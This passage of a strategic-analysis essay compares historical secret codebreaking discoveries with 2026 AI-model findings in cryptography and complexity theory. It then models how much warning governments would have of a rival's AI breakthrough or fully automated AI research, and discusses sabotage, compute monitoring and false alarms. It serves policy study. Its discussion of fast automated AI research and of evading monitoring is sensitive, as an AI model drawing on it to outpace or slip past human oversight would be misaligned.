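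A Polish book mentioned the break in 1967, but few people abroad noticed. The break became widely known through a French intelligence officer's memoir in 1973 and F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, more than 40 years after Rejewski's discovery. At least one other government, the Soviet Union's, had learned of it much sooner, because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley during the war, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow.

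### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography is the best-documented case of a secret discovery that outsiders soon repeated, although it is a way of protecting messages rather than breaking them. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key needed to read it.

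James Ellis of GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, had the idea of public-key cryptography in 1969. He argued in an internal paper of January 1970 that it was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ weeks earlier, found one in November 1973. It works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Cocks later said the idea took him about half an hour. His colleague Malcolm Williamson looked for a flaw in it, found none, and wrote up a different method in January 1974 and a simpler version in August 1976.

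Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the open at Stanford, published the general idea in November 1976, and with it essentially the same method as Williamson's simpler version. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found RSA in April 1977, and Cocks's method turned out to be a special case of it. Outsiders therefore took nearly seven years to catch up with Ellis, about three and a half years with Cocks, and three months with Williamson's last version.

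GCHQ disclosed Ellis's paper in December 1997, a month after he died. It had kept the paper secret for almost 28 years, but the idea had been public for the last 21, when GCHQ was hiding only that it had been first. It had told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), and nobody has published a count of the people who knew. The method required no special facilities, but it was slow on the computers of the early 1970s and GCHQ did not put it into wide use. Wide use would also have revealed the secret, because everyone who encrypts a message has to know how the method works.

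### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used around the world. By 1974 its designers had found a powerful way to attack ciphers of this kind. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and examines the differences between the results. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. IBM chose the substitution tables inside DES to resist this attack. The NSA also knew of the attack, and after discussions with the agency, IBM kept its reasons for choosing the tables secret.

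Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method, named it differential cryptanalysis and presented it in 1990. They could break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their 1992 attack on the full sixteen-round version was impractical because it needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, about 140 trillion. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* that his team had known of the method 20 years earlier. He explained that disclosing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography, since it worked against many other ciphers.

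The secret had left a trace in the tables, which were public. Diffie, Hellman and several colleagues examined them in 1976, found structure that chance would not explain, and suspected that the NSA might have planted a weakness. Biham and Shamir later showed that even small changes to the tables could make DES much weaker, so at least some of the structure was there to strengthen the cipher. The critics had correctly sensed that the designers knew something they did not, but they guessed wrong about what it was.

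| | Enigma | Public-key cryptography | Differential cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | December 1932 | 1969 to 1974 | By 1974 |
| Rediscovery | None by the British before the Poles told them; no German discovery of the break | 1976 and 1977 | 1990 |
| Public acknowledgement | 1973 and 1974 | 1997 | 1994 |
| People who knew | Thousands | A small group at GCHQ and some at the NSA | IBM's designers and an unknown number at the NSA |
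| What it took to use | More than 300 bombes | An ordinary computer | A personal computer for weak ciphers; impractical against DES |

These cases don't establish a typical interval before rediscovery. Outside research on ciphers grew a great deal between 1976 and 1990, yet differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden for longer than public-key cryptography had. The number of insiders doesn't predict the interval either, since the secret with the most insiders lasted longest. Historians can study only secrets that came out. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA claims to be the country's largest employer of mathematicians. The agency may hold discoveries that nobody outside has repeated in 50 years, so the true average interval may be longer than the average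 for known cases.

### The discoveries of autumn 2026

AI models made several discoveries of this kind in the autumn of 2026, and three of them can be compared with the older cases. In one, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes a logical formula true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c satisfies the hypothesis.

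OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own the next day. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that two academics had published simpler proofs by 28 October. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, in 14 million output tokens. That many tokens would cost about $700 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's figures for a large open model suggest that one rack of 72 chips could produce them in less than half an hour.

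Nobody could have used the discovery to break anything. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm beats trying every choice only on formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Anthropic's lattice results followed on 30 November. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and hard problems about them underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. One of the four papers describes a quantum attack on two of the new standards, and the other three support the security of such systems. Anthropic showed the work to a panel of cryptographers before publication. They estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels, as Martin reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not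 a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Rumours had circulated for two weeks before the results came out, including false claims that an AI had broken RSA.

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies issued a separate, more serious warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, promised to bring forward its own timetable for retiring older ciphers.

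On the same day, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the agency had heard of it from the United States through classified channels. The British had also needed an ally to tell them of the Enigma breakthrough.

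Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld the methods and the exact dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they and the government had been discussing the matter since the summer.

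### Traceless discovery and quick rediscovery

The autumn's events provide evidence of both. Running one rack for half an hour would not change how a data centre looks from above, and the government learned of the unpublished weaknesses because the companies told it. But training the models that made the discoveries had taken enormous numbers of chips. Compute monitoring could have identified the companies most likely to make such a discovery, but not the week they made it or what it was.

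The case for rapid rediscovery is good but easy to overstate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers on 3-SAT appeared a day apart, no doubt partly because Anthropic had little reason to hold its paper back once OpenAI had published. Anthropic had kept its algorithm to itself for 11 days, and OpenAI may have found its own before or after Anthropic did. Either way, two laboratories independently reached a result that complexity theorists had failed to find since 1999, probably within weeks of each other.

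Anthropic and OpenAI say they found unpublished weaknesses "separately", but do not say whether they found the same one. VandeHei describes at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. That suggests several models became good enough for this kind of work at about the same time. Only Anthropic, however, is known to have discovered the lattice attack.

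American laboratories are also unusually likely to repeat one another's work, because they hire from one another and train models of similar ability, largely on the same published mathematics. A Chinese laboratory with a weaker model might need longer or succeed by a different route. A foreign state that had found the same weakness and kept it secret would not appear in the record.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew first. If it did, the episode would look much more like DES, with a secret lasting years before outsiders found it. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is some evidence against this, since his agency is a close partner of the NSA, although the NSA does not have to tell its partners everything.

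AI could make the rediscovery of secret breakthroughs more predictable. In the 1970s, rediscovery depended on a few people, such as Diffie, taking an interest in a neglected subject. If a model can find a weakness for a modest sum, anyone who later obtains an equally able model can probably find the same weakness by asking the model to look for it. The time between discovery and rediscovery would then be roughly the time others take to obtain such a model, plus the time before someone thinks to try. It would be shorter if they already knew there was something to find.

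By that reasoning, Chinese laboratories might be months away from repeating the American discoveries. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind, while CAISI has put the gap at about eight months. According to the same report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, and Anthropic has lost nearly two months as a result. That is most of a 90-day lead and about a quarter of an eight-month one. The pause may keep dangerous results from spreading, but it also deprives the government of its best evidence of what a rival's models might soon find.

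### What it costs to use a discovery

The discoveries in the table ranged from ones that a personal computer could exploit to one that needed hundreds of purpose-built machines. The weaknesses of 2026 seem to take a lot of compute to exploit. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals.

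In modern codebreaking, as in AI, a state may already own the hardware it needs to exploit a breakthrough. A bombe was useless for anything but breaking Enigma, so a German spy who found a hall full of them would have learned a great deal. But a data centre that is attacking a cipher or using a secret training method looks from outside like one serving customers.

Cryptanalysis and AI differ in how much computation one idea can save. Suppose that breaking a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ operations, a common design target, and that each operation is as simple as those used to rate AI chips. Huawei's site at Horinger, running at its theoretical speed, would need about 67 billion years. If a mathematician found a way to do it in 2⁹⁰ operations, the site would need about 90 days. Both times are too short, because real attacks use more complicated steps and AI chips suit them poorly. But the idea would have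 cut the number of operations by a factor of about 275 billion, which is far larger than any plausible error in counting chips.

By comparison, the highest estimate of total progress in language-model algorithms from 2012 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold, and that progress took many people a decade. A better algorithm is therefore likely to change what a known fleet of AI chips can do less suddenly than the codebreaking precedent suggests. But the precedent also shows that steady past progress does not rule out a jump, because nobody could have used the rate at which codebreaking machines were improving to predict the arrival of a particular idea.

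### How easily the discoverer can be sure

A codebreaker can check a method in private by seeing whether it turns an intercepted message into sensible German. Mathematical results have also become easier to check, and both companies accompanied their work on 3-SAT with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Williamson, by contrast, had to search Cocks's method for flaws by hand, and doubts remained about whether such methods were secure.

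A new training method often has to be tested on a large model. This takes more chips and more people than checking a proof, so a spy or an inspector has more to find. The difference is smaller for post-training methods and for faster ways of doing the same calculation.

When a result is easy to check, its discoverer can confirm it without conspicuous activity, which helps keep it secret. But others can also rediscover it more easily, because their AI models can generate thousands of candidate ideas and discard the failures. Rediscovery should therefore be faster in cryptography and mathematics than in the parts of AI research that need long, expensive experiments. A large-scale training method might leave more traces than a new attack on a cipher and still take rivals longer to reproduce.

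### How many people know

Thousands of people at Bletchley kept their work secret for three decades, which makes it harder to assume that a large secret AI project would leak. But they were at war, the law bound them to silence, and most saw only a small part of the work. Staff at an AI company can resign and join a competitor, and many are foreign nationals. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. This would exclude some of the people now best able to do it.

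So far, the companies and officials involved in 2026 have kept the methods more secret than the methods' existence. The discussions stayed private for months, and Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters when Google and Anthropic had stopped work and what rules the NSA was proposing. The press had also reported OpenAI's pause two days before the public warning.

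A rival government may need only a report that a laboratory has abruptly stopped publishing on a subject, or that officials have asked it to pause, to know where its intelligence service should look and what its researchers should attempt. The Cairncross case shows, however, that a secret can reach one government decades before it reaches the public, so a state without spies of its own can take little comfort from the absence of press reports.

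### What gives the owner away

A state that reads another's messages benefits without doing anything the victim can see. It risks exposure only when it acts on what it has read, which is why the Allies staged their reconnaissance flights. Using an AI system to break into networks or analyse stolen data can be just as easy to hide, but using one to design new weapons is harder to hide because somebody has to build them. A company that sells access to a better model also reveals what the model can do, though customers may learn little about how its developers trained it.

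Defensive measures can also reveal a discovery. The tables in DES did so to anyone able to interpret them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA issued guidance in December 2026 telling operators to remove several common encryption methods, without saying that any of them was broken. Within two days Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, had inferred from the choice of methods that the hidden discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. Soghoian quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier as saying he had heard something similar from a source he considered reliable.

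Valsorda may be wrong, as the critics of DES were about the purpose of its tables. But the behaviour of people with inside knowledge is also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company would be very unlikely to do that for a purely theoretical flaw.

A government that acquired a decisive AI method might leave similar signs by moving researchers into guarded buildings or defending its networks against attacks that nobody else could yet carry out. These signs would be harder to interpret than a list of ciphers to remove, because governments also secure laboratories for ordinary reasons. They also would not have to publish instructions for protecting a country against a new training algorithm.

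A victim of codebreaking can change the cipher, a remedy with no close equivalent in AI. Germany shut the Allies out for ten months by adding a fourth rotor to its naval cipher machine, even though its navy had not discovered that they were breaking the cipher. However, a new cipher protects only future messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can, and a later warning will not make that information unreadable.

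The biggest difference between AI and codebreaking is that a better training method may help to find the next one. Solving Enigma gave the Allies information but did not make their mathematicians any cleverer. OpenAI and Anthropic could match each other's work on 3-SAT because their models were about equally capable. If a state pulled well ahead in secret, nobody else would have a model able to repeat its discoveries, and its rivals might go on matching one another's results without realising that they were all behind.

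## Whether warning would come early enough to act on

A government that detects a rival's breakthrough may still be too late to do anything about it. The warning margin is the time it has left over after it has responded:

warning margin = lead time − (time to assess + time to decide + time to act)

If the margin is negative, the rival's capability becomes dangerous before the government has finished acting. Lead time begins only when officials believe the evidence, and the time to act runs until the action takes effect. For example, an order to repair vulnerable networks protects nobody until engineers make the repairs.

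### Three cases

Suppose a government needs two months to assess a warning, one to decide and three to act, or six months in all. That is not unusually slow. The American government issued its most forceful order 66 days after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, and its own network defenders were still waiting for the model in June.

The table applies this response time to three developments, with dates in months from the start of each. The numbers are illustrative, though the twenty months of construction match the construction time at Huawei's Horinger site.

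| | Hardware-led programme | Better algorithm on known chips | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Builders clear the land | Researchers find the method | AI takes over all the research |
| Credible detection | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 2 |
| Capability becomes dangerous | Month 23 | Month 6 | Month 4 |
| Lead time | 19 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Response time | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
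| Warning margin | +13 months | −5 months | −4 months |
| Change that reverses the sign | Officials believe the warning only in month 20 (−3) | The rival needs two years to build weapons around the model (+17) | The same progress takes a year (+4) |

The hardware-led programme finishes its first building in month 20 and trains the decisive model over the next three months. Its large positive margin depends on officials accepting in month 4 that the site is meant for something dangerous. Satellite images would look much the same if the owner were building a commercial cloud service. Officials could argue about the site until month 17 and still respond in time, but they would be three months late if they waited for training to begin.

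With the better algorithm, the rival spends a month confirming its method, three months training a model and two months turning the model into a tool for breaking into networks. None of this changes the hardware, so compute monitoring misses it and the government learns of it from a spy in month 5. Even a spy who reported the discovery the day it happened would give the government only the six months it needs, with no margin for delay.

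The most important factor in this case is how long the rival takes to turn the model into power. If it wanted a new drone force and needed two years to build one, the danger would arrive in month 28, and even the late report would come 17 months earlier. The late report comes before the danger whenever this last step takes more than seven months.

In the automated-research case, three years of AI progress happen in four months. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40 per cent chance of progress at least that fast once a company has fully automated its research. The government finds out after two months and needs another six to respond, so it acts four months too late. Even if it had found out immediately, it would have been two months late. Only a slower recursion or a faster response would give it enough time. If detection still took two months and the response six, the recursion would have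 to last more than eight months.

Even the four months may overstate the time available to act. Three years of progress in four months is nine times the ordinary pace. At that pace, a rival eight months behind would catch up in one month if the leader kept to the ordinary pace. A government that relied on its lead would therefore lose it before the spy's report arrived.

The table also uses the same response time for all kinds of evidence, which is optimistic. Officials can easily understand a photograph of a building site, but they would probably need longer to assess a spy's account of a training method, especially if the method had never been published and their own experts could not quickly test it.

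### Days, weeks or months

The most direct dispute about speed concerns an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research, which the MAIM proposal treats as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take days to weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

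Abecassis's own essay, which MIRI published in April 2025, cites Hendrycks's estimate of months, then adds that others think a recursion could plausibly go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. It gives no figure of days or weeks. His main objection, that this red line comes too late, applies at either speed. By then, a developer might be very close to a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal, and he considers the monitoring and speed of response needed to prevent this practically unattainable.

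The reply about months to years therefore answers only part of the objection, because a few months would be too short for the government in the table, though years would be ample. If a system less capable than superintelligence could already build the cyberweapon, lead time should also be measured to that system instead. In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after undertaking machine-speed AI research". They use this to explain why states would fear a recursion, but it also means that states would have little time to stop one.

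Their case is stronger if the response is sabotage that a state has prepared in advance. They point out that cyber commands are supposed to prepare such attacks anyway. Suppose the government could assess the warning in two weeks, decide in one week and disable the rival's project in one more. In the automated-research case, it would then act with a month to spare instead of four months too late.

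Sabotage might slow a rival's project without stopping it. Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in such an exercise, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. A slowdown still has some value. If sabotage halved the pace of a project two months from completion, the defender would gain two months, but it would have to use them for something other than more of the same sabotage.

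The two sides also need to agree on when a recursion starts. Two analysts might agree that a recursion takes four months and still disagree about whether one has begun. Abecassis raises the problem of "salami slicing", in which a rival advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. He expects the help that AI gives to researchers to increase smoothly. At Anthropic, for example, AI did a larger share of the research each month from March to August 2026, and nobody outside the company could have identified a decisive week.

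Both sides would welcome an earlier warning. Abecassis wants red lines around chip factories and large concentrations of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say their proposed inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines, with wider safety margins, if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as one. In the automated-research case, a credible warning six months before full automation would give the government ten months of lead time and a positive margin of four months, but it would have to rely on weaker evidence.

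### Why earlier alarms are less reliable

Early in a dangerous project, its owner mostly does the same things as the owners of harmless projects, such as buying chips, hiring researchers and using AI to write code. An alarm that responds to these signs will catch more dangerous projects in time, but it will also go off for many harmless ones.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a given project is a dash for a dangerous capability. Monitors raise an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good monitoring system. Out of 1,000 projects, 20 are dangerous and 16 of those set off an alarm. Of the 980 harmless projects, 98 also set one off. That makes 114 alarms, of which 16 are right:

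16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

The alarm is still useful. It raises the estimated chance of a serious threat sevenfold, to 14 per cent, and if no alarm sounds, the chance falls to less than half a per cent. A 14 per cent chance is a good reason to redirect spies, check vulnerable networks and question the rival's diplomats. The government loses little by doing these things if the alarm is false.

A state that responded to every alarm with force, however, would attack a harmless project about six times in seven. If an attack were certain to stop a dangerous project, this policy would be worthwhile only if the expected harm from such a project were more than seven times the expected harm from an attack, including the risk of war. If attacks worked only half the time, the harm from the project would have to be more than fourteen times as great.

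A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might well think the harm was that great. It would then be willing to start a war on evidence that is usually wrong. Its rivals could do the same calculation, so even a state with no dangerous project would have reason to fear an attack.

The Iraq war shows how a false alarm can survive expert scrutiny. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) recall the 2002 American intelligence estimate that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The analysts knew that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons, had deceived others about them and had repeatedly obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no evidence of the programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that if a rival refuses to talk and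 hardens its sites, it will amply confirm its intentions, but Iraq's obstruction also looked like confirmation.

Better evidence can make the alarm much more reliable, mainly by reducing false alarms. If the monitors caught every dangerous project but still raised false alarms for 10 per cent of harmless ones, only 17 per cent of alarms would be genuine. If they kept the 80 per cent detection rate but raised false alarms for only 1 per cent of harmless projects, 62 per cent would be genuine. When real threats are rare, a government considering force therefore gains far more from ruling out innocent explanations than from finding more suspicious sites.

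A second alarm from an equally good and completely independent source would raise the estimated chance of danger from 14 to 57 per cent. Real sources are rarely that independent. An analyst studying satellite images and another studying chip sales may both be reacting to the same new data centre, in which case the second alarm adds little. Waiting for confirmation also uses up lead time, and in the automated-research case a month's wait would take half the time remaining.

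False alarms also make later warnings harder to believe. Officials who have prepared for a breakthrough that never came may take longer to accept the next warning. The Dutch, for example, had heard many earlier dates for the German attack before they received the correct one in May 1940. If a harmless rival has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 41 per cent.

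Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer: begin with milder sabotage and escalate only if the rival continues. This suits an alarm with a 14 per cent chance of being right much better than a missile strike would. But they also say that, if communication has failed, early escalation can itself signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. With an early alarm this unreliable, most states that received the signal would not have crossed one, and they might reasonably conclude that the sender was attacking them without cause.

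### Why officials fail to act

In 1978, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures usually came from the leaders who received the intelligence, and less often from the people who collected or analysed it. He titled a 1980 article *Surprise Despite Warning*. On this view, collecting better intelligence does not help much if leaders are slow to act on it.

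Langan Riekhof and Lin list several reasons why leaders may be unprepared for something they were warned about. The warning may have come too early, the event may have seemed unlikely, leaders may have been busy with more immediate threats, or the warning may not have fitted their agenda. Some leaders ignored the experts out of hubris. At least the first two reasons would apply to an early warning of an AI breakthrough, because it would concern an unlikely event that might be a year away.

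Analysts can also be wrong about a threat they have partly seen. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that before the Tet offensive of 1968, American analysts had evidence of a Communist build-up but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Borer and his co-authors count Tet as a case of unambiguous warning that leaders failed to recognise. If historians still disagree about whether the analysts or the leaders were at fault, officials in a crisis would struggle to tell whether to gather more intelligence or act on what they had.

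Sometimes the evidence never reaches one person who could interpret it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers delayed information sharing between foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement. Langan Riekhof and Lin say the American surprise at DeepSeek-R1 had a similar cause, because officials did not talk often enough to the researchers who had been following the company.

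Reviews after a surprise tend to concentrate on failures of warning, which lets policymakers avoid blame for their own inaction. Langan Riekhof and Lin want these reviews to examine why officials did not heed the warnings or make contingency plans, and what harm the inaction caused. They also suggest giving decision-makers a permanent devil's advocate, who would make them consider and prepare for unlikely events.

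These remedies could shorten the time to decide, but they could also make officials too willing to act. Studies of strategic surprise start from disasters, so they contain few of the warnings that officials rightly ignored. A leader who knew that a later review would punish inaction might respond to all 114 alarms in the example above, including the 98 false ones. A fair review would also have to consider the harm done by unnecessary action.

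### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND, the American research organisation, has been running exercises on how governments might respond to AGI. According to RAND, participants in its Day After AGI series play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the meeting, in which they discuss what a crisis means for American security, consider options from their staffs, and recommend a response.

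*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. Participants first received intelligence reports warning that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on trying to reach AGI within twelve months. Later, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

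This is a much better warning than compute monitoring could provide, since it includes the rival's intention, budget and deadline. Even so, participants still had much of the assessment to do within the warning margin. They had to judge whether China could reach AGI in twelve months and whether the American company had really reached it already. They also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

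Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, and that depended partly on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a major advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Others, who were more worried about threats to humanity, were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

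Bypassing normal procedures would speed up the decision, but those procedures give other departments a chance to challenge the evidence, which is valuable if an alarm has only a 14 per cent chance of being right. The participants most convinced that time was short made the recommendations that would leave the least opportunity to discover a mistake.

Some popular responses would have been slow. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American AI companies. Both might be sensible over several years, but the first building at Horinger took about twenty months, and the Chinese programme in the scenario was supposed to finish in twelve months. Participants also suggested giving companies access to sensitive or classified data, which could have been faster.

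Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, tested the response to an attack that had already begun. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants across four runs stressed the need for rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents and a response plan written before the crisis. Rapid analysis would speed up assessment, and having a plan ready would speed up both the decision and the action.

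RAND has since used the same platform for economic crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, by Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026), draws on 26 games RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. It concludes that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of their jobs very quickly. Even with warning, a government would need time to build new ways of supporting those workers.

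The exercises are better evidence of how people reason than of how long a real government would take to respond. Girven, of RAND, describes AGI policy as "still largely speculative". The players also start in a scheduled meeting where AI is the only subject. Real senior officials would first have to make time for it while handling other crises, so their response would probably take longer.

### What better intelligence would change

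In August 2026, IFP proposed two changes to how American intelligence agencies follow foreign AI. One would have the NSA, the CIA and the FBI work in a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology, in the same place and under common leadership. The other would improve the agencies' ability to monitor foreign compute without the owner's cooperation.

The joint organisation would collect information on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, companies' computer systems and the chip industry. IFP wants technology analysts from several agencies to see all the raw intelligence from intercepted communications and human sources, so that they can warn senior leaders when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk. It also wants the agencies to hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collect, and the White House to set all this up through a classified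 memorandum.

This proposal would mainly make detection earlier and assessment faster, and these two stages are the weakest in the two cases where hardware reveals least. Suppose the joint organisation learned of the better algorithm the day it was discovered and cut assessment from two months to two weeks. The margin would improve from a shortfall of five months to a surplus of one and a half. With the same improvements, the government in the automated-research case would still be about two weeks short.

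Such quick detection is a best case, because it requires a spy in the right laboratory before the discovery, and recruiting one can take years. But information about what researchers are doing also helps rule out harmless explanations, so the proposal could reduce false alarms. It might make an alarm reliable enough to justify diplomatic pressure or sanctions, even if not an attack.

Wider access to raw intelligence could let more analysts connect a researcher's message with a suspicious chip purchase, the kind of connection that agencies missed before September 2001. But each additional reader could also expose the source, and an agency with one valuable informant in a Chinese laboratory might be reluctant to let hundreds of people read the reports. The proposal would need to protect sources without recreating the barriers to sharing that it is meant to remove.

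IFP proposes that intelligence agencies monitor compute by combining satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. The agencies would try to learn where foreign competitors have large quantities of compute and how they are using it. IFP wants this mainly to support agreements on AI. If a country agreed to limits before better verification technology was ready, other governments would need confidence that it had no large unreported data centres.

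The proposal is well designed for that purpose. It would also improve detection of a hardware-led programme, but the margin there is already thirteen months, and the main danger is that officials will not believe what the site is for. Satellites and chip records would barely change the margin for a better algorithm run on known chips. Intercepted messages and human sources might change it, because they could reveal how a rival is using those chips. This part of the proposal overlaps with the joint organisation's work.

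IFP compares compute monitoring to the way intelligence agencies support international inspectors by tracking fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Chips, like fissile material, are scarce and physical. However, nuclear inspectors have a fairly stable estimate of how much material a bomb requires, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Analysts tracking chips would have to keep revising what counts as a dangerous quantity, and a secret algorithm could make their latest figure wrong.

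Neither proposal would do much to shorten the time to decide or act, which together take four of the six months in the table. IFP addresses decisions elsewhere in the same plan. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and to write guidelines in advance on what should happen if AI capability begins to rise very rapidly. The guidelines would include "if-then" commitments to respond in a particular way if capability or risk reaches a certain level.

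IFP designed those guidelines for American companies, whose models CAISI can examine. A government could write similar commitments for foreign breakthroughs, but it would often have to apply them without knowing whether the rival had reached the threshold. An automatic attack would then be reckless. It would be safer to agree in advance on small, reversible steps, such as alerting network operators or reassigning analysts, which officials could order within hours of an alarm even if it was probably false.

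## Security policy that does not depend on advance warning

A government that may learn of a breakthrough too late can try to respond faster, or it can take its most important measures before any warning arrives. Measures already in place do not depend on officials having time to assess a warning, decide how to respond and act. Nuclear planners faced this choice in the late 1950s, when missiles began to cut the warning time for an attack to minutes.

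### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles once its sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads land, so it needs sensors that are fast and reliable. A country that rides out an attack retaliates after the warheads land, so it needs weapons that can survive them.

*Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) reports that a new radar network in the early 1960s gave American commanders about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. The first long-range missiles took up to fifteen minutes to launch, so preparing them could use up the whole warning. Later missiles could launch in seconds, which left more time to decide but did not make the warning more reliable. One night in 1980, Burr recounts, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was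 about to call Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other systems showed no attack.

Weapons that could survive an attack reduced the need to act on such reports. In August 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, rejected an air force plan for missile-warning satellites, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important. A president with enough missiles in such silos and on submarines hidden at sea could wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate. Strategists call this a secure second strike, which Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* defines as the ability to retaliate even after an enemy has tried to eliminate one's nuclear forces. An enemy that knows a country has this ability has little to gain from a surprise attack.

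If an attack is real, the United States will retaliate whether or not it can launch early. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* concludes that the option to launch early makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a defence of the option on the same site, cites Montoya and Kemp's estimate that at least 100, and possibly 200, American land-based missiles would survive a Russian first strike.

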